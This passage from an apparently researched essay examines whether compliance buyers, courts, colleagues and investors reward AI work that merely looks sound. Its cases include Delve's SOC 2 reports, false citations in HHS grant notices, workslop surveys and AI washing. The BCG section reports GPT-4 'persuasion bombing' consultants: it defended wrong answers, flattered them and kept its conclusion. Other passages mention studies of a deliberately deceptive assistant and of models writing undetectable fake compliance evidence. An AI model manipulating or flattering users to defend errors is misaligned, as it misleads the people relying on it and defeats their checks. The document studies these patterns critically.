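The AICPA has since proposed changes to SOC 2. *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that the public can comment on new criteria until January 15, 2027. *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) describes a further proposal on how companies describe their systems. The accuser alleges that nobody applied the criteria independently, and if that is true, better criteria would not help much. According to *AICPA weighs PE and tech impact on audit independence* (Cohn, 2026), the AICPA is also considering how private equity and technology affect auditors' independence,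 which seems closer to the problem.

### How much of this was AI?

The accuser says that Delve's product was "practically devoid of any real AI", although the company's marketing makes this look like a case of AI producing plausible compliance documents. By this account, the product was mostly forms, templates and places to upload screenshots. Its AI assistant told the accuser more than half the time that the evidence in the platform was insufficient. Kaushik disputes this, citing more than 600 automated tests and AI that automated 70% of a security questionnaire.

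If the accuser is right, companies were willing to buy cheap, fast proof of compliance, and Delve could supply it with ordinary templates. The case would then provide a lot of evidence about demand for certificates but little about AI output. Delve said in March 2026 that it had more than 1,700 customers.

Language models could make fake compliance evidence harder to expose. Part of the case against Delve rests on hundreds of reports with the same text. A model could write different board minutes for every company, with suitable names and plausible disagreements, so comparing reports would not reveal the fabrication. But a model can also check a policy against the system logs, and the assistant that kept objecting to its own platform's evidence is a small sign that AI can help challenge evidence produced for show.

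### The teen pregnancy notices

The other major case of 2026 concerns US federal grants to reduce teen pregnancy, which Congress has funded since 2010. Three quarters of the grant money must go to repeating programs "proven effective through rigorous evaluation", and the rest pays for developing and testing new ones. In June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services issued two notices inviting applications, with a new requirement that programs teach abstinence and "body literacy", which the notices define as understanding how the body functions in a state of health. The department also ended existing grants. Two counties, a Planned Parenthood affiliate and the sex-education group SIECUS sued.

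Kate Talmor, one of their attorneys, looked up the seven articles that the notices cited and could not find five of them as cited. Two seemed to be invented. The other three had titles similar to those of real articles in different journals. According to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), the real articles did not support the department's claims either. One was about sexually transmitted infections among adults with multiple partners, but the department had cited it for a claim about how adolescents make decisions.

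The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) says the studies "appear either not to exist or not to support the propositions" and calls this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". The court did not find that the department had used AI. It was ruling at an early stage, on evidence the government had not rebutted.

On August 19, *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) barred the department from applying the new policy until the case is decided. The judge declined to restore the grants the department had already ended, because another court may have sole authority over them. In mid-September, the parties were still arguing about whether the department had to hold the funds, according to Georgetown Law’s list of filings.

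The doubtful citations take up one passage of a 61-page opinion, and the plaintiffs would probably have won the injunction without them. The US District Court for the District of Columbia held that the policy was likely arbitrary and capricious, the legal term for a decision that an agency has not reasonably made or explained. It gave several grounds:

- The notices did not define key terms, such as "normalizing" sexual activity, so applicants could not know how to comply.
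- The department ignored evidence that teaching only abstinence does not generally reduce teen pregnancy, and gave no reason for making every program teach body literacy.
- It changed its policy sharply without acknowledging the change.

Seven genuine background articles would not have fixed most of this. The department admitted a "near absence" of educational standards for body literacy, and the record contained no existing program that centered on body literacy and met the other new terms. The court remarked that nobody can replicate a program that has never been run, but it did not decide whether the policy also broke the funding law.

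### Reasons on paper

Crosscheck argues that the false citations appeared exactly where the law required evidence and none existed. This is fair for the larger pool of money, because a condition on those grants required proof that the approach works. It fits the smaller pool less well, because Congress set that money aside for untested ideas. Crosscheck also contrasts the pattern with random sloppiness, but Talmor's declaration suggests that the seven articles may have been the only ones the notices cited, in which case the errors could not have appeared anywhere else.

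A rule of administrative law better explains why an agency would want footnotes. A court reviewing a decision considers only the reasons the agency gave at the time. At the hearing, the government's lawyer said that not all programming had to cover abstinence or body literacy, but the judge disregarded this because it contradicted the notices. An agency therefore needs a written justification before anyone sues, whether or not the reasons in it persuaded the officials who made the decision. A language model can quickly write one with references.

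The same rule gives bad reasons more serious consequences. A government lawyer can't defend an agency's decision in court by supplying better sources than the agency used, so the agency may have to make the decision again. Deloitte, by contrast, could replace the references in its Australian report and keep its findings.

Edelman's explanation of discrimination cases also fits this one, although the outcome was different. She found that judges deferred to employers when plaintiffs were weak and the facts were hard to observe. Here the plaintiffs included two county governments with lawyers and a lot of funding at stake, and the facts were easy to check because anyone can look up a journal article. A small charity that never applied under the new terms would not have exposed anything.

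### Other official documents

Journalists have found invented sources in several other government documents. OrthoAtlanta's *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* says that The Washington Post found citations that could not be verified in the 2025 "MAHA Report" on children's health. The same department's secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had led that report. The news site NOTUS had first reported that seven of the report's sources did not exist. The White House blamed formatting problems and issued a corrected version.

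In 2024 the Alaska Beacon reported that a draft state policy on cellphones in schools cited nonexistent studies. The education commissioner had used AI for a first draft, and some of its false references remained when the document reached the state board of education. CBC News found at least 15 nonexistent sources in a 2025 plan for schools in Newfoundland and Labrador. One was a film that the writers, or a model they used, had copied from a made-up example in a university's guide to citing sources.

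As with the consulting reports, these cases can't show how common the problem is.

### Appearance, carelessness or fraud

An invented source can reach the public because readers reward documents for looking right, because somebody was careless, or because somebody meant to deceive. More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A supplier might commit fraud because customers pay for appearance alone, and a writer might be careless because nobody has objected.

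Whether a false claim is fraud depends on what the person making it knew. *Indian origin ex-CEO of AiNet pays USD 1.8 million* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the former head of the data-center company AiNet paid $1.8 million in August 2026 to resolve a false-claims case connected with an allegedly falsified certificate. American law on false claims against the government counts reckless disregard for the truth as knowledge. Someone who puts AI-written references in a claim for government money and deliberately avoids checking them could therefore come close to fraud without learning that one is false.

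In Delve's case, the most important evidence would be the messages between Delve and the auditors and the dates on the auditors' working papers. These could help show whether the auditors signed results for tests they knew nobody had done, which would be fraud, or tested the controls but relied too heavily on Delve's drafts, which would be careless. The free repeat audits could provide evidence on whether the original reports were accurate, if new examiners start from the original evidence and record their findings before the customer fixes anything.

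In the agency's case, the relevant records are drafts and AI chat logs. They could show whether an official asked for studies supporting a conclusion already reached, and whether anyone saw a warning that the studies might not exist. The location of the errors is weak evidence of intent, because a model is more likely to invent a study when no real one supports the claim. A careless official could therefore end up with false citations where evidence was missing. People also misattribute things for ordinary reasons. Crosscheck's own article credits the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., with a sentence that a different appeals court wrote.

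Neither set of records would show whether anyone rewarded the appearance of compliance. The closest evidence of a reward in these cases is the accuser's statement that an inaccurate security page helped close deals, but it comes from one anonymous customer. Researchers could compare how often large customers signed contracts with startups that had quick SOC 2 reports and with similar startups that had thorough ones. They could also ask the customers' purchasing staff how much of the reports they had read. If both groups of startups won contracts equally often, and few of the staff had read past the auditor's opinion, a startup would have had little commercial reason to pay for the thorough examination.

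## Do colleagues and managers notice and penalize polished but weak AI work?

Employees should be more likely to notice plausible but useless work from a colleague than customers are to notice it in a compliance file. A customer can file a security certificate without reading it, but an employee who receives a memo from a colleague usually has to act on it. If the memo is useless, the employee may find out within the hour, and knows who sent it.

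In 2025, researchers at BetterUp, which sells coaching to employers, and at Stanford University's Social Media Lab popularized the word "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to advance the task. They surveyed American desk workers about how often they receive workslop and what they think of the people who send it.

### What office workers report

In BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”*, about 40% of the workers surveyed believed they had received workslop in the previous month. On average, they estimated that it made up 15.4% of the work they received. More managers reported receiving it (54%) than employees who manage nobody (38.5%). Dealing with each case took an average of 1 hour and 51 minutes. Of the workers surveyed, 53% admitted that at least some of the work they sent might be workslop.

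The survey then asked recipients, "How did receiving this work change your perception of your colleague?" For each of several qualities, they could answer that they now saw the sender as having less of it, the same or more. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* gives the shares who answered "less":

| Quality | Recipients who thought less of the sender |
|---|---|
| Creative | 54% |
| Capable | 50% |
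| Reliable | 49% |
| Trustworthy | 42% |
| Intelligent | 37% |

About a third also said they would be less willing to work with that person again. Few recipients thought more highly of the sender.

These recipients judged that the polished work lacked substance and held it against the sender, which is evidence against the idea that organizations reward AI work for looking right. Employees with a reputation for being unreliable can lose good projects and eventually a promotion, so the penalty could deter people from sending such work.

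The evidence has some weaknesses. Workers were recalling something they had already judged to be bad, and what they say about a colleague in a survey may not affect how they treat that colleague. They also had to guess whether AI had produced the work. BetterUp has a commercial interest in the problem. It says that workslop is much less common where teams trust each other and workers have a confident attitude to AI, that employers can develop both, and that its platform is built to help.

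The sample size is also unclear. BetterUp gives it as 1,004 in the text of one page, but as 1,150 in a graphic on the same page and in its other summary. *Workslop*, a research preprint, gives 962. In the preprint, 38% had received workslop and 52.7% had sent some. These results are close to BetterUp's and appear to come from the same project, so they shouldn't count as a replication.

BetterUp's most quoted figure, that workslop costs a company with 10,000 employees $9 million a year, should also be read with caution. Multiplying a cost of $186 a month per recipient by the 40% of employees who receive workslop gives about $8.9 million a year, but this counts only the time recipients lose. BetterUp also says that dealing with workslop takes about 20 minutes longer than the sender would have needed to do the work properly. If senders put all the time they saved to good use, the company's net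 loss would be closer to 20 minutes per case than to the 111 minutes recipients lose, or about $1.6 million a year. The true figure is probably between the two, since producing workslop also takes time.

A survey of 1,000 American workers by Zety, which sells résumé templates, also found a penalty. HR Dive reports that 74% said receiving workslop lowered their trust in the quality of the sender's work, and more than half had received it from a manager or supervisor. Zety has less to gain from the result than BetterUp does, but its survey also relies on workers' recollections.

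For *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 Microsoft employees and surveyed 1,534. They used the answers to draw up an "AI work etiquette", a set of obligations that employees believe they owe each other when they prepare, share and take responsibility for work done with AI. Microsoft sells AI tools and its staff use them routinely, so its employees may have clearer expectations than most. The etiquette describes what people think they should do, which may differ from what they do when a deadline is close.

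### Work that nobody recognizes as weak

A survey of recipients can count only the workslop they recognized, because a reader who was fooled would remember the report as a good one. The survey therefore measures what happens to senders after someone notices weak work, but not how often people notice it.

Weak work can escape a penalty because the reader doesn't notice the problem, or because the reader notices and doesn't mind. Institutional theory describes only the second case. A manager who approves a false report believing it is true wanted accuracy and failed to get it, whereas one who knows the figures are doubtful but approves the report because it will satisfy the board is rewarding appearance. A manager who suspects a problem and takes care not to look is closer to the second case. Better tools for finding errors would help the manager who believed the report, but not the one who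 knew the figures were doubtful.

The best-known experiment on whether readers notice polished but weak AI work dates from 2023. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, 2026) gave realistic tasks to 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG). In one part, 373 of them had to advise the chief executive of an invented company on which of its brands had the most growth potential. They received a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer.

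The researchers had designed this case with BCG so that consultants would do well and GPT-4, then the most capable model available, would struggle. They randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and brief training in how to use it. Graders then rated how clear, coherent and persuasive each recommendation was.

| Group | Correct recommendations | Average rating (1–10) |
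|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and training | 60% | 7.3 |

The group with the lowest share of correct answers received the highest ratings. GPT-4 raised the ratings of wrong answers as well as correct ones. Among consultants who chose the wrong brand, those with GPT-4 scored 1.8 points higher than those without it, and those with GPT-4 and training scored 1.4 points higher, after adjusting for differences between consultants.

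Without AI, correct recommendations received an average rating of 6.0 and wrong ones 5.3, so the rating was a weak guide to correctness even then. If we add the estimated effects of GPT-4 to these averages, wrong recommendations written with AI would average about 7, roughly one point above correct ones written without it. This comparison is rough, partly because only about 20 consultants in the group without AI chose the wrong brand.

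The graders were BCG consultants who had not taken part and business students with grading experience. They followed a rubric based on how workplaces evaluate such work, but the researchers did not tell them the right answer or ask them to find it. They therefore had little chance to penalize a wrong recommendation, and their ratings don't show a preference for wrong ones. But managers who read a strategy recommendation often don't know the right answer either. A manager who judged by clarity and coherence would have rated the consultants who relied on GPT-4 higher.

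To separate the two explanations, the researchers could change the experiment slightly by telling half of the graders which brand was correct and asking all of them who deserves a bonus. If the informed graders marked the wrong recommendations down sharply, the others had merely failed to notice the errors. If the informed graders still gave bonuses for well-written wrong answers, they would be rewarding appearance, as the theory predicts.

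The other 385 consultants worked on 18 tasks for launching a new shoe, which GPT-4 could do well. Those with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked about 25% faster, and graders rated their answers about a third higher. Managers who prefer AI-assisted work are therefore often right. But these tasks had no correct answer, so "quality" again meant the graders' opinion. When the researchers asked design students with footwear experience to judge the shoe ideas for creativity and ignore spelling and grammar, AI raised the scores by only 12–14%. This may be because experts are less easily impressed by polish, but creativity is also a narrower measure than overall quality.

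GPT-4 is now very old, and a current model might well solve the brand case. That would mean fewer wrong recommendations, but readers would be no better at recognizing those that remain.

### Consultants who challenged the model

Some of the BCG consultants questioned GPT-4's answers. Steven Randazzo and colleagues, including several researchers from the original experiment, studied the records of these conversations. *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, which Walsh wrote for MIT's business school, describes their findings. When a consultant asked for clarification or pointed out an inconsistency, GPT-4 tended to defend its first answer with more figures. If the consultant persisted, it apologized, flattered the consultant and promised to be transparent, but kept its conclusion. After further questions, it used a wider range of arguments. Randazzo and colleagues call this "persuasion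 bombing".

Walsh reports that 72 consultants tried to validate the model's output. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports that 244 took part in the study, which is also the number in the two groups that had GPT-4 for the brand case. If no one else questioned the model, only about 30% did so. The rest may have checked its answer against the interview notes on their own, which would leave no trace in the conversation.

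These findings suggest that a consultant who cares about accuracy can notice a problem, try to check it and still submit the wrong answer. Questioning the model was a poor way to check because it had already misread the evidence. The researchers recommend checking facts outside the conversation and using separate AI systems to criticize the first one's output, although those systems may make the same errors.

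The records show what GPT-4 wrote, but on their own they can't show that its arguments changed anybody's mind. Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, objects that the model is dated and doubts that the case has a single correct answer. He adds that a business student might also defend an answer against a professor's judgment. If he is right about the case, "wrong" in both studies means "different from what BCG's experts concluded", though most of the consultants without AI reached the experts' answer.

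More recent experiments used questions with definite answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people 30 two-choice questions about subjects such as physics and probability. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant. The researchers had instructed it to always argue for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others.

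When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right 38%. Jones and colleagues treat the two assistants as equally persuasive. In another of the experiments, participants trusted AI advisors more often than human ones (83% against 65%).

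Unlike a normal office tool, the assistant deliberately argued for falsehoods, and the researchers had chosen questions that people find hard. The participants in the first experiment were psychology students whose jobs didn't depend on their answers. But the result fits the distinction between technical and institutional environments, because people stopped trusting a bad advisor only when they quickly learned that it was wrong.

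### Tools that the employer provides

Employees might check AI output less when their own company supplies the AI, because they assume somebody has already tested it. Meyer and Rowan's logic of confidence would predict this.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on AI systems that an organization offers in its own name, such as a service chatbot or an employer's knowledge tool. It separates three questions that other studies tend to merge: whether users suspect that an answer may be wrong (skepticism), whether they check it (verification), and whether it affects their decision (reliance). A user can suspect an error without checking, or check and still miss it.

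Blanchard and colleagues' table covers 18 studies, most of them on neighboring topics such as AI-assisted search. All 18 examine reliance, but by their classification only six examine verification and two examine skepticism. The review therefore gives no general rate at which users check. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that the field has yet to produce the evidence needed to determine whether an organization's endorsement makes users check less.

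The studies are more informative about what prompts people to check AI answers. General warnings that AI can make mistakes have weak and mixed effects. Showing sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, probably because it made checking easier. Explanations without sources made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, apparently because an explained answer seems complete. A company might therefore add explanations to make its tool look trustworthy, which would make errors harder to catch.

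In one study in the review, 77 people used a language model into which researchers had inserted plausible false information. Those who relied on the model too much often copied whole paragraphs, and some accepted false information even after hesitating over it. The hesitation suggests that these people had some suspicion but didn't act on it. They may have lacked the time to check, or decided that checking wasn't worth the effort in an experiment.

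*AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026), a small field study, followed a company's introduction of an AI search tool for questions about pay, leave and other personnel matters. Of 25 employees surveyed, 13 never or rarely clicked on the sources the tool provided. Some didn't need to, because the answer was enough for a simple question. One employee interviewed said that people "innately trust things internally" and were trusting AI too much. Another, who helped manage the product, said the company tells users they may use AI but "the risk is on you."

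This arrangement could produce errors that are nobody's responsibility, because employees assume the company has checked the tool while the company expects employees to check the answers. But average trust in the new tool was only slightly higher than in the old search system (3.9 against 3.7). The study also didn't compare the tool with the same tool under an outside brand, so it can't isolate the effect of the employer's endorsement.

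### People who notice and say nothing

The evidence so far is mostly about readers who miss errors. Less of it is about readers who recognize weak work and let it pass, which is where institutional theory would be most relevant.

In the BetterUp survey, 34% of recipients said they had told teammates or supervisors about the workslop, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds*. The other two thirds apparently did not report it, and some of those who did told only their peers. A sender can therefore lose a colleague's respect without the person who decides on pay hearing about it.

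Employees find it harder to complain about poor AI work when it comes from a superior. MacLellan (2025), in *AI promised to revolutionize productivity. Instead, ‘workslop’ is a giant time suck*, quotes a project manager who received such work from a supervisor, felt uncomfortable confronting her, and redid it, which delayed other projects. The supervisor may never have learned that the work was poor, and the finished project would have made both of them look competent.

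Zety's research also asked employees whether workslop is acceptable where they work. HR Dive reports that 39% called it completely unacceptable and said it was corrected, while 31% called it somewhat unacceptable but tolerated. The 31% are the closest evidence in these surveys of workplaces where people notice weak work and tolerate it. But they may tolerate it without rewarding it, since a team might put up with a bad memo because it is harmless, because correcting it would take longer than ignoring it, or because the boss sent it.

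Senders still benefit when recipients say nothing about weak AI work. The project manager in MacLellan's article cared about accuracy and ensured it, but the supervisor kept the advantage of having delegated the work to a machine. If this happens often, senders have little reason to change, even in an office where everybody dislikes workslop.

### What managers reward

By BetterUp's estimates, a sender who submits workslop can avoid about an hour and a half of work, and the recipient then spends almost two hours on it. A manager who oversees both employees and knows how they spent their time would want to stop this, but one who sees only how many documents each has finished would regard the sender as more productive. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, employees respond by putting their effort into what the manager counts.

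A target for AI use could have a similar effect. If a company rewards employees for using an AI tool every day, they can meet the target by generating summaries that nobody needs. Because the target measures use, an employee who spends an afternoon checking one AI-written report would score lower than one who generates ten.

The surveys suggest that leaders commonly encourage AI use, although encouragement is weaker than a target tied to pay. In BetterUp's survey, 41% of workers said their leaders had encouraged them to use AI without explaining how or why. The preprint *Workslop* finds that people sent more polished but weak AI work if their organization encouraged AI use, if they had little say over how they used AI, and if they did not feel safe speaking up at work.

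These are correlations, and the first could arise even if companies don't reward bad work. Employees at companies that encourage AI presumably produce more AI-assisted work, so more of them will have sent some workslop even if the quality is the same as elsewhere. A better measure would be the share of AI-assisted documents that recipients had to redo before and after a company introduced a target.

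The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside* describes a later stage of the problem, in which the companies that pushed hardest to adopt AI find their work getting worse. Low-quality output enters a company's stock of information, and later work draws on it. If so, leaving AI output unchecked does serious harm that no single employee has much reason to prevent. But the article also cites the 2025 survey's figure of $9 million a year, so it is not fully independent of that survey.

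Many employees spend time improving AI output. In a survey of business users by Zapier, which sells software for automating work, respondents spent an average of 4.5 hours a week revising or redoing AI output, according to Tech Newsday's *Survey shows workers spend up to 4.5 hours a week*. Only 2% said that they typically didn't need to revise it. This is evidence against the idea that employees forward whatever a model produces. However, the total combines fact-checking with rewriting and new prompts, so employees could spend most of that time improving how the work sounds and little of it checking accuracy.

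Managers who want to reward checking also have trouble seeing it. The University of Melbourne's *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* describes a survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries, in which 61% had avoided revealing that they used AI and 55% had passed off AI-generated material as their own. They had some reason to, since Schilke and Reimann found that people who disclose AI use are trusted less. Choudhuri and colleagues point out that recipients therefore need information that senders are penalized for giving. A manager who doesn't know that a model wrote the first draft won't know to check its references more closely than a human writer's.

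Jeffrey Hancock, who directs the Stanford lab, told Fortune that teams experience less workslop if their members criticize each other's work, accept criticism and hold high standards. This may be because such teams attract people who wouldn't send workslop anyway. But if criticism itself reduces workslop, managers could encourage it by asking the author of a report where one of its figures came from. Authors can answer in a minute if they have checked the figure, but will usually struggle if they have only polished the text.

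## Do investors and lenders reward companies for appearing to use AI?

A company can gain legitimacy from using AI, whatever the quality of the memos and reports its employees write with it. Investors and lenders rarely see those documents. They read the company's annual report and announcements, and if they expect a modern company to use AI, a statement that it does may satisfy them. Adopting AI is then ceremonial in itself, much like having a personnel department in Meyer and Rowan's account. The rewards are easier to measure than a manager's approval because they appear in share prices and borrowing costs.

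AI washing means overstating a company's AI use or capability to outsiders. In *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, Elsayed (2026) describes it as an attempt to gain "digital legitimacy" through claims that the company's technology supports weakly or not at all. Elsayed notes that many people see adopting the newest technology as a strategic necessity, and that AI has become a symbol of modernity. On this view, companies face a new institutional pressure, because a company with no use for AI may still look backward without it. The paper is conceptual and doesn't test whether this pressure exists.

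### Plans that companies announced and never used

The best precedent comes from American companies in the 1980s. Shareholders complained that chief executives put their own interests first, and many companies responded with long-term incentive plans, which reward top managers for meeting profit targets over several years. In *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, Westphal and Zajac (1998) studied 408 large and medium-sized companies and found 197 new plans adopted between 1985 and 1991. In 102 cases, the company never made an award.

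Westphal and Zajac measured investors' reactions by excess returns, meaning how much more a share gained than expected, based on shares of similar risk. They also noted whether the company had explained the plan as a way to align managers' interests with shareholders'. The table gives average excess returns over the two days ending when the company mailed the announcement.

| Announcement | Plans the company used | Plans the company never used |
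|---|---|---|
| All plans | 1.85% | 2.13% |
| With the shareholder explanation | 2.15% | 2.83% |
| Without it | 1.44% | 1.37% |

For a company worth $1 billion, 2.13% is about $21 million. The explanation took almost no effort to write but made a large difference to the gain, whereas whether a company used its plan made no significant difference. The excess return for unused plans was still about 2% over roughly 13 months. Companies with unused plans were also less likely than companies with no new plan to separate the jobs of chief executive and board chair afterward, so adopting a plan they didn't use may have helped them avoid a more substantial reform.

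These investors may have cared about substance. Companies that used their plans announced the first awards in the same document as the plan, so a careful reader could see when a company had announced none. But the reader couldn't know that none would ever follow, so an investor who expected awards the next year was making a reasonable mistake.

Ignorance is a less convincing explanation for how investors reacted to share repurchase plans, in which a company announces that it will buy back some of its own shares but doesn't have to say when. Kellogg Insight's *(When and How) Do Markets Learn?* (2008) summarizes a later study by Zajac and Westphal of 463 companies and 860 repurchase plans announced between 1980 and 1994. Investors reacted badly at first because they took a buyback as a sign that the company had no better use for its cash. From the mid-1980s they reacted well because they had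 come to believe that managers would otherwise waste the money. Their reaction kept improving as companies carried out fewer of the plans, even though evidence of empty announcements should have made investors more skeptical.

*Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) suggests why investors might buy a company's shares even when they suspect its plan is empty. They have to guess how other investors will react, and other investors have usually reacted well to similar plans, so buying can be sensible. The reasoning is the same as in Schelling's example of two people who can't communicate and go to Grand Central because each expects the other to go there.

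In an average year with a plan open, the 412 companies in the same study bought back only about 9% of the shares still available under it. They bought less when the chief executive had more power over the board, and when their directors also sat on the boards of companies that had left plans unfulfilled. The practice may have spread because directors learned from those boards that an announcement was enough. However, companies that share directors may be alike in other ways, and a lawsuit or a price war can stop a buyback that managers intended.

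*Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (Westphal and Zajac, 1994) found that companies that adopted the plans early were more likely to mean what they announced, while later adopters may have been seeking legitimacy. Tolbert and Zucker drew a similar conclusion about American cities, but they had to infer the motive, whereas Westphal and Zajac could at least see whether companies had used the plans they had adopted.

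### Cheaper borrowing in China

The most direct evidence that companies are rewarded for appearing to use AI comes from Chinese borrowing costs. In *Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used 34,924 annual observations of listed companies from 2015 to 2024. They counted the AI keywords in each company's annual report, then estimated how many to expect given its AI patents, finances and industry. They classed a company as AI washing if its reports exceeded that estimate on average between 2015 and 2020.

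Xu and colleagues measured borrowing costs as interest, fees and other financing expenses divided by total liabilities. This ratio averaged 1.69%. Before 2021, the AI-washing group paid about 0.3–0.4 percentage points less than the other companies, or 3–4 million yuan a year on liabilities of 1 billion yuan.

After China's 14th Five-Year Plan made AI a national priority in 2021, the AI-washing group's advantage in borrowing costs shrank to about 10–15 basis points. Xu and colleagues estimate that the group's borrowing costs rose by 12.5 basis points more than the comparison group's, after allowing for differences between companies and for trends in each industry and province. The extra rise was 18 basis points for the third of the AI-washing group with the most excess AI talk, and statistically indistinguishable from zero for the third with the least. The paper is inconsistent about whether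 the remaining gap is statistically significant, so the advantage clearly shrank but may not have disappeared.

The Five-Year Plan set no penalty for exaggeration. Xu and colleagues argue that it made information about AI more valuable to lenders, who began comparing companies' claims with their patents. In support of this, the increase was larger for companies that more financial analysts followed and smaller for companies near many banks, perhaps because lenders there had other ways of knowing their borrowers. Relative to the comparison group, the AI-washing companies also reduced their AI talk and obtained more AI patents after 2021. If the argument is right, lenders rewarded AI talk only until they began checking it, and their checking pushed companies to develop real AI.

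### Empty talk or early investment?

These findings depend on whether the measure identifies exaggeration. It would count a company as AI washing if the company wrote about its first AI investments years before it had a patent, as a new investor in AI may do. It would also count a retailer that buys a forecasting tool and uses it every day but never files a patent.

Xu and colleagues tried to rule this out. The estimated increase was still 11 basis points when they excluded information technology companies, which often protect software in other ways, and about 10 when they used patent applications instead of granted patents. Using applications helps with the company whose patents have not yet been granted, but not with the retailer. Xu and colleagues also argue that a company guarding trade secrets would say less about its technology, but such a company can still boast of using AI without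 revealing how the system works.

A more basic problem is that this way of measuring AI washing can't show how common exaggeration is. It estimates how much AI talk to expect by averaging across companies, so some companies will always exceed the estimate, even if all of them are honest. If they all exaggerate equally, the method won't detect it. It can only identify companies that talk about AI unusually much given their patents.

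Xu and colleagues offer outside evidence that the excess talk is deceptive. Companies with more of it were more likely to receive government innovation subsidies and to commit regulatory violations the next year. The subsidies are weak evidence because governments also give them to companies just starting real projects. The violations are more suggestive, but they may not have involved AI.

The borrowing measure has a weakness too. Total liabilities include unpaid bills to suppliers, which often carry no interest, so a company that relies heavily on supplier credit will seem to borrow cheaply.

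Several things could also explain why the advantage shrank. Lenders may have learned to check claims, as Xu and colleagues believe. They may also have feared future regulation or become disappointed with AI in general. The study found no sign that companies with regulatory violations or inquiries faced an extra penalty for AI washing. This is evidence against direct punishment as the cause, but lenders could still have worried about rules that nobody had enforced yet.

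Disappointment with AI is harder to rule out. If lenders had lost faith in AI, they should also have stopped favoring companies with real AI patents. But the comparison group is companies that talk about AI no more than expected, which can include companies that have few AI patents and say little about AI. Comparing the AI-washing companies only with those that hold many AI patents would be a better test. The Five-Year Plan explanation also doesn't quite fit the timing, because average borrowing costs in the two groups began to converge the year before the plan.

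### What American companies write about AI

Researchers can measure AI talk more precisely by reading what it describes. In *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, Karasan (2026) collected 33,064 regulatory filings by 653 companies that had belonged to the S&P 500 index of large American companies at some point between 2017 and 2025. A keyword search found 26,279 passages about AI. A language model then classified each passage as current use, a plan, a pilot project, a more general statement, or uncertain. To count as current use, a passage had to name the company or one of its units, an AI technology and an application, and state explicitly that the system was in use or already implemented.

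The model ran three times on each passage and counted the passage as describing current use if at least two runs agreed. It missed almost half of the passages that did describe current use. Karasan corrected the totals using 1,000 passages that a person had annotated. AI gave some help in reviewing the annotations.

| Measure | 2017–2022 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI passages per 100 filings | 29 | 185 |
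| Passages on current use per 100 filings | 8 | 25 |
| Share of AI passages on current use | 26% | 13% |

The paradox in the title is that companies report using AI much more often than before, yet these reports make up a smaller share of what they write about AI. Karasan calls this dilution, as distinct from displacement, in which empty talk replaces reports of real use and their number falls too. Nearly nine tenths of the growth in AI passages came from passages that didn't describe current use. Most of these were general or uncertain, and the share describing plans hardly changed.

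Many of the general passages may serve a purpose other than boasting. They include warnings about AI risks, which seem unlikely to impress investors. A risk warning may be closer to Meyer and Rowan's No Smoking sign. Karasan says the data don't establish that legitimacy-seeking caused the pattern.

The yearly figures also show why a word count can mislead. In 2023, AI passages rose from 44 to 71 per 100 filings, while reports of current use stayed at about nine. Those reports then rose to 25 in 2024 and 39 in 2025. If the same companies accounted for both increases, a researcher counting words in 2023 would have mistaken some early investment for empty talk. Karasan did not follow individual companies over time, so this is only a possibility.

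The study measures what companies wrote, without checking whether their systems exist or how investors reacted. Karasan cites Nishant and colleagues (2024), who found that stock market reactions to announcements of AI adoption depend on both substance and rhetoric.

### The cost of pretending

Regulators can penalize companies for false claims about AI. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false statements about their use of AI. The firms paid a combined $400,000 in penalties without admitting or denying the findings. A fine of that size is small for a large company, but a public accusation of dishonesty may cost it more.

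Enforcement can also be slow. In the Chinese data, companies with more excess AI talk were no more likely than others to face a regulatory inquiry the following year, but more likely to face one the year after that. If AI talk caused the whole borrowing gap before 2021, a company with liabilities of 1 billion yuan would have saved 3.5 million yuan a year by exaggerating. A fine of 20 million yuan would outweigh that saving only if the chance of being fined in a given year were above 17.5%. Lenders who check claims themselves can remove the saving without waiting for a regulator.

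Regulators can punish false claims about AI more easily than vague ones. If a company says its AI chooses its investments, a regulator can ask to see the system, but a statement that AI is transforming the industry leaves very little to test. Karasan's results suggest that general language of this kind has grown faster than specific claims of use.

### Rewards for AI and demand for accuracy

None of these studies measures the accuracy of what AI produces. A lender may offer a delivery company a cheaper loan because its annual report describes AI route planning, but the company still wants the routes to be right because it pays for the fuel and the drivers' time. It can therefore profit when investors and lenders are impressed by AI in general, while insisting on accurate output from its own system. If a company claims to use AI but doesn't, there is no output to check for accuracy.

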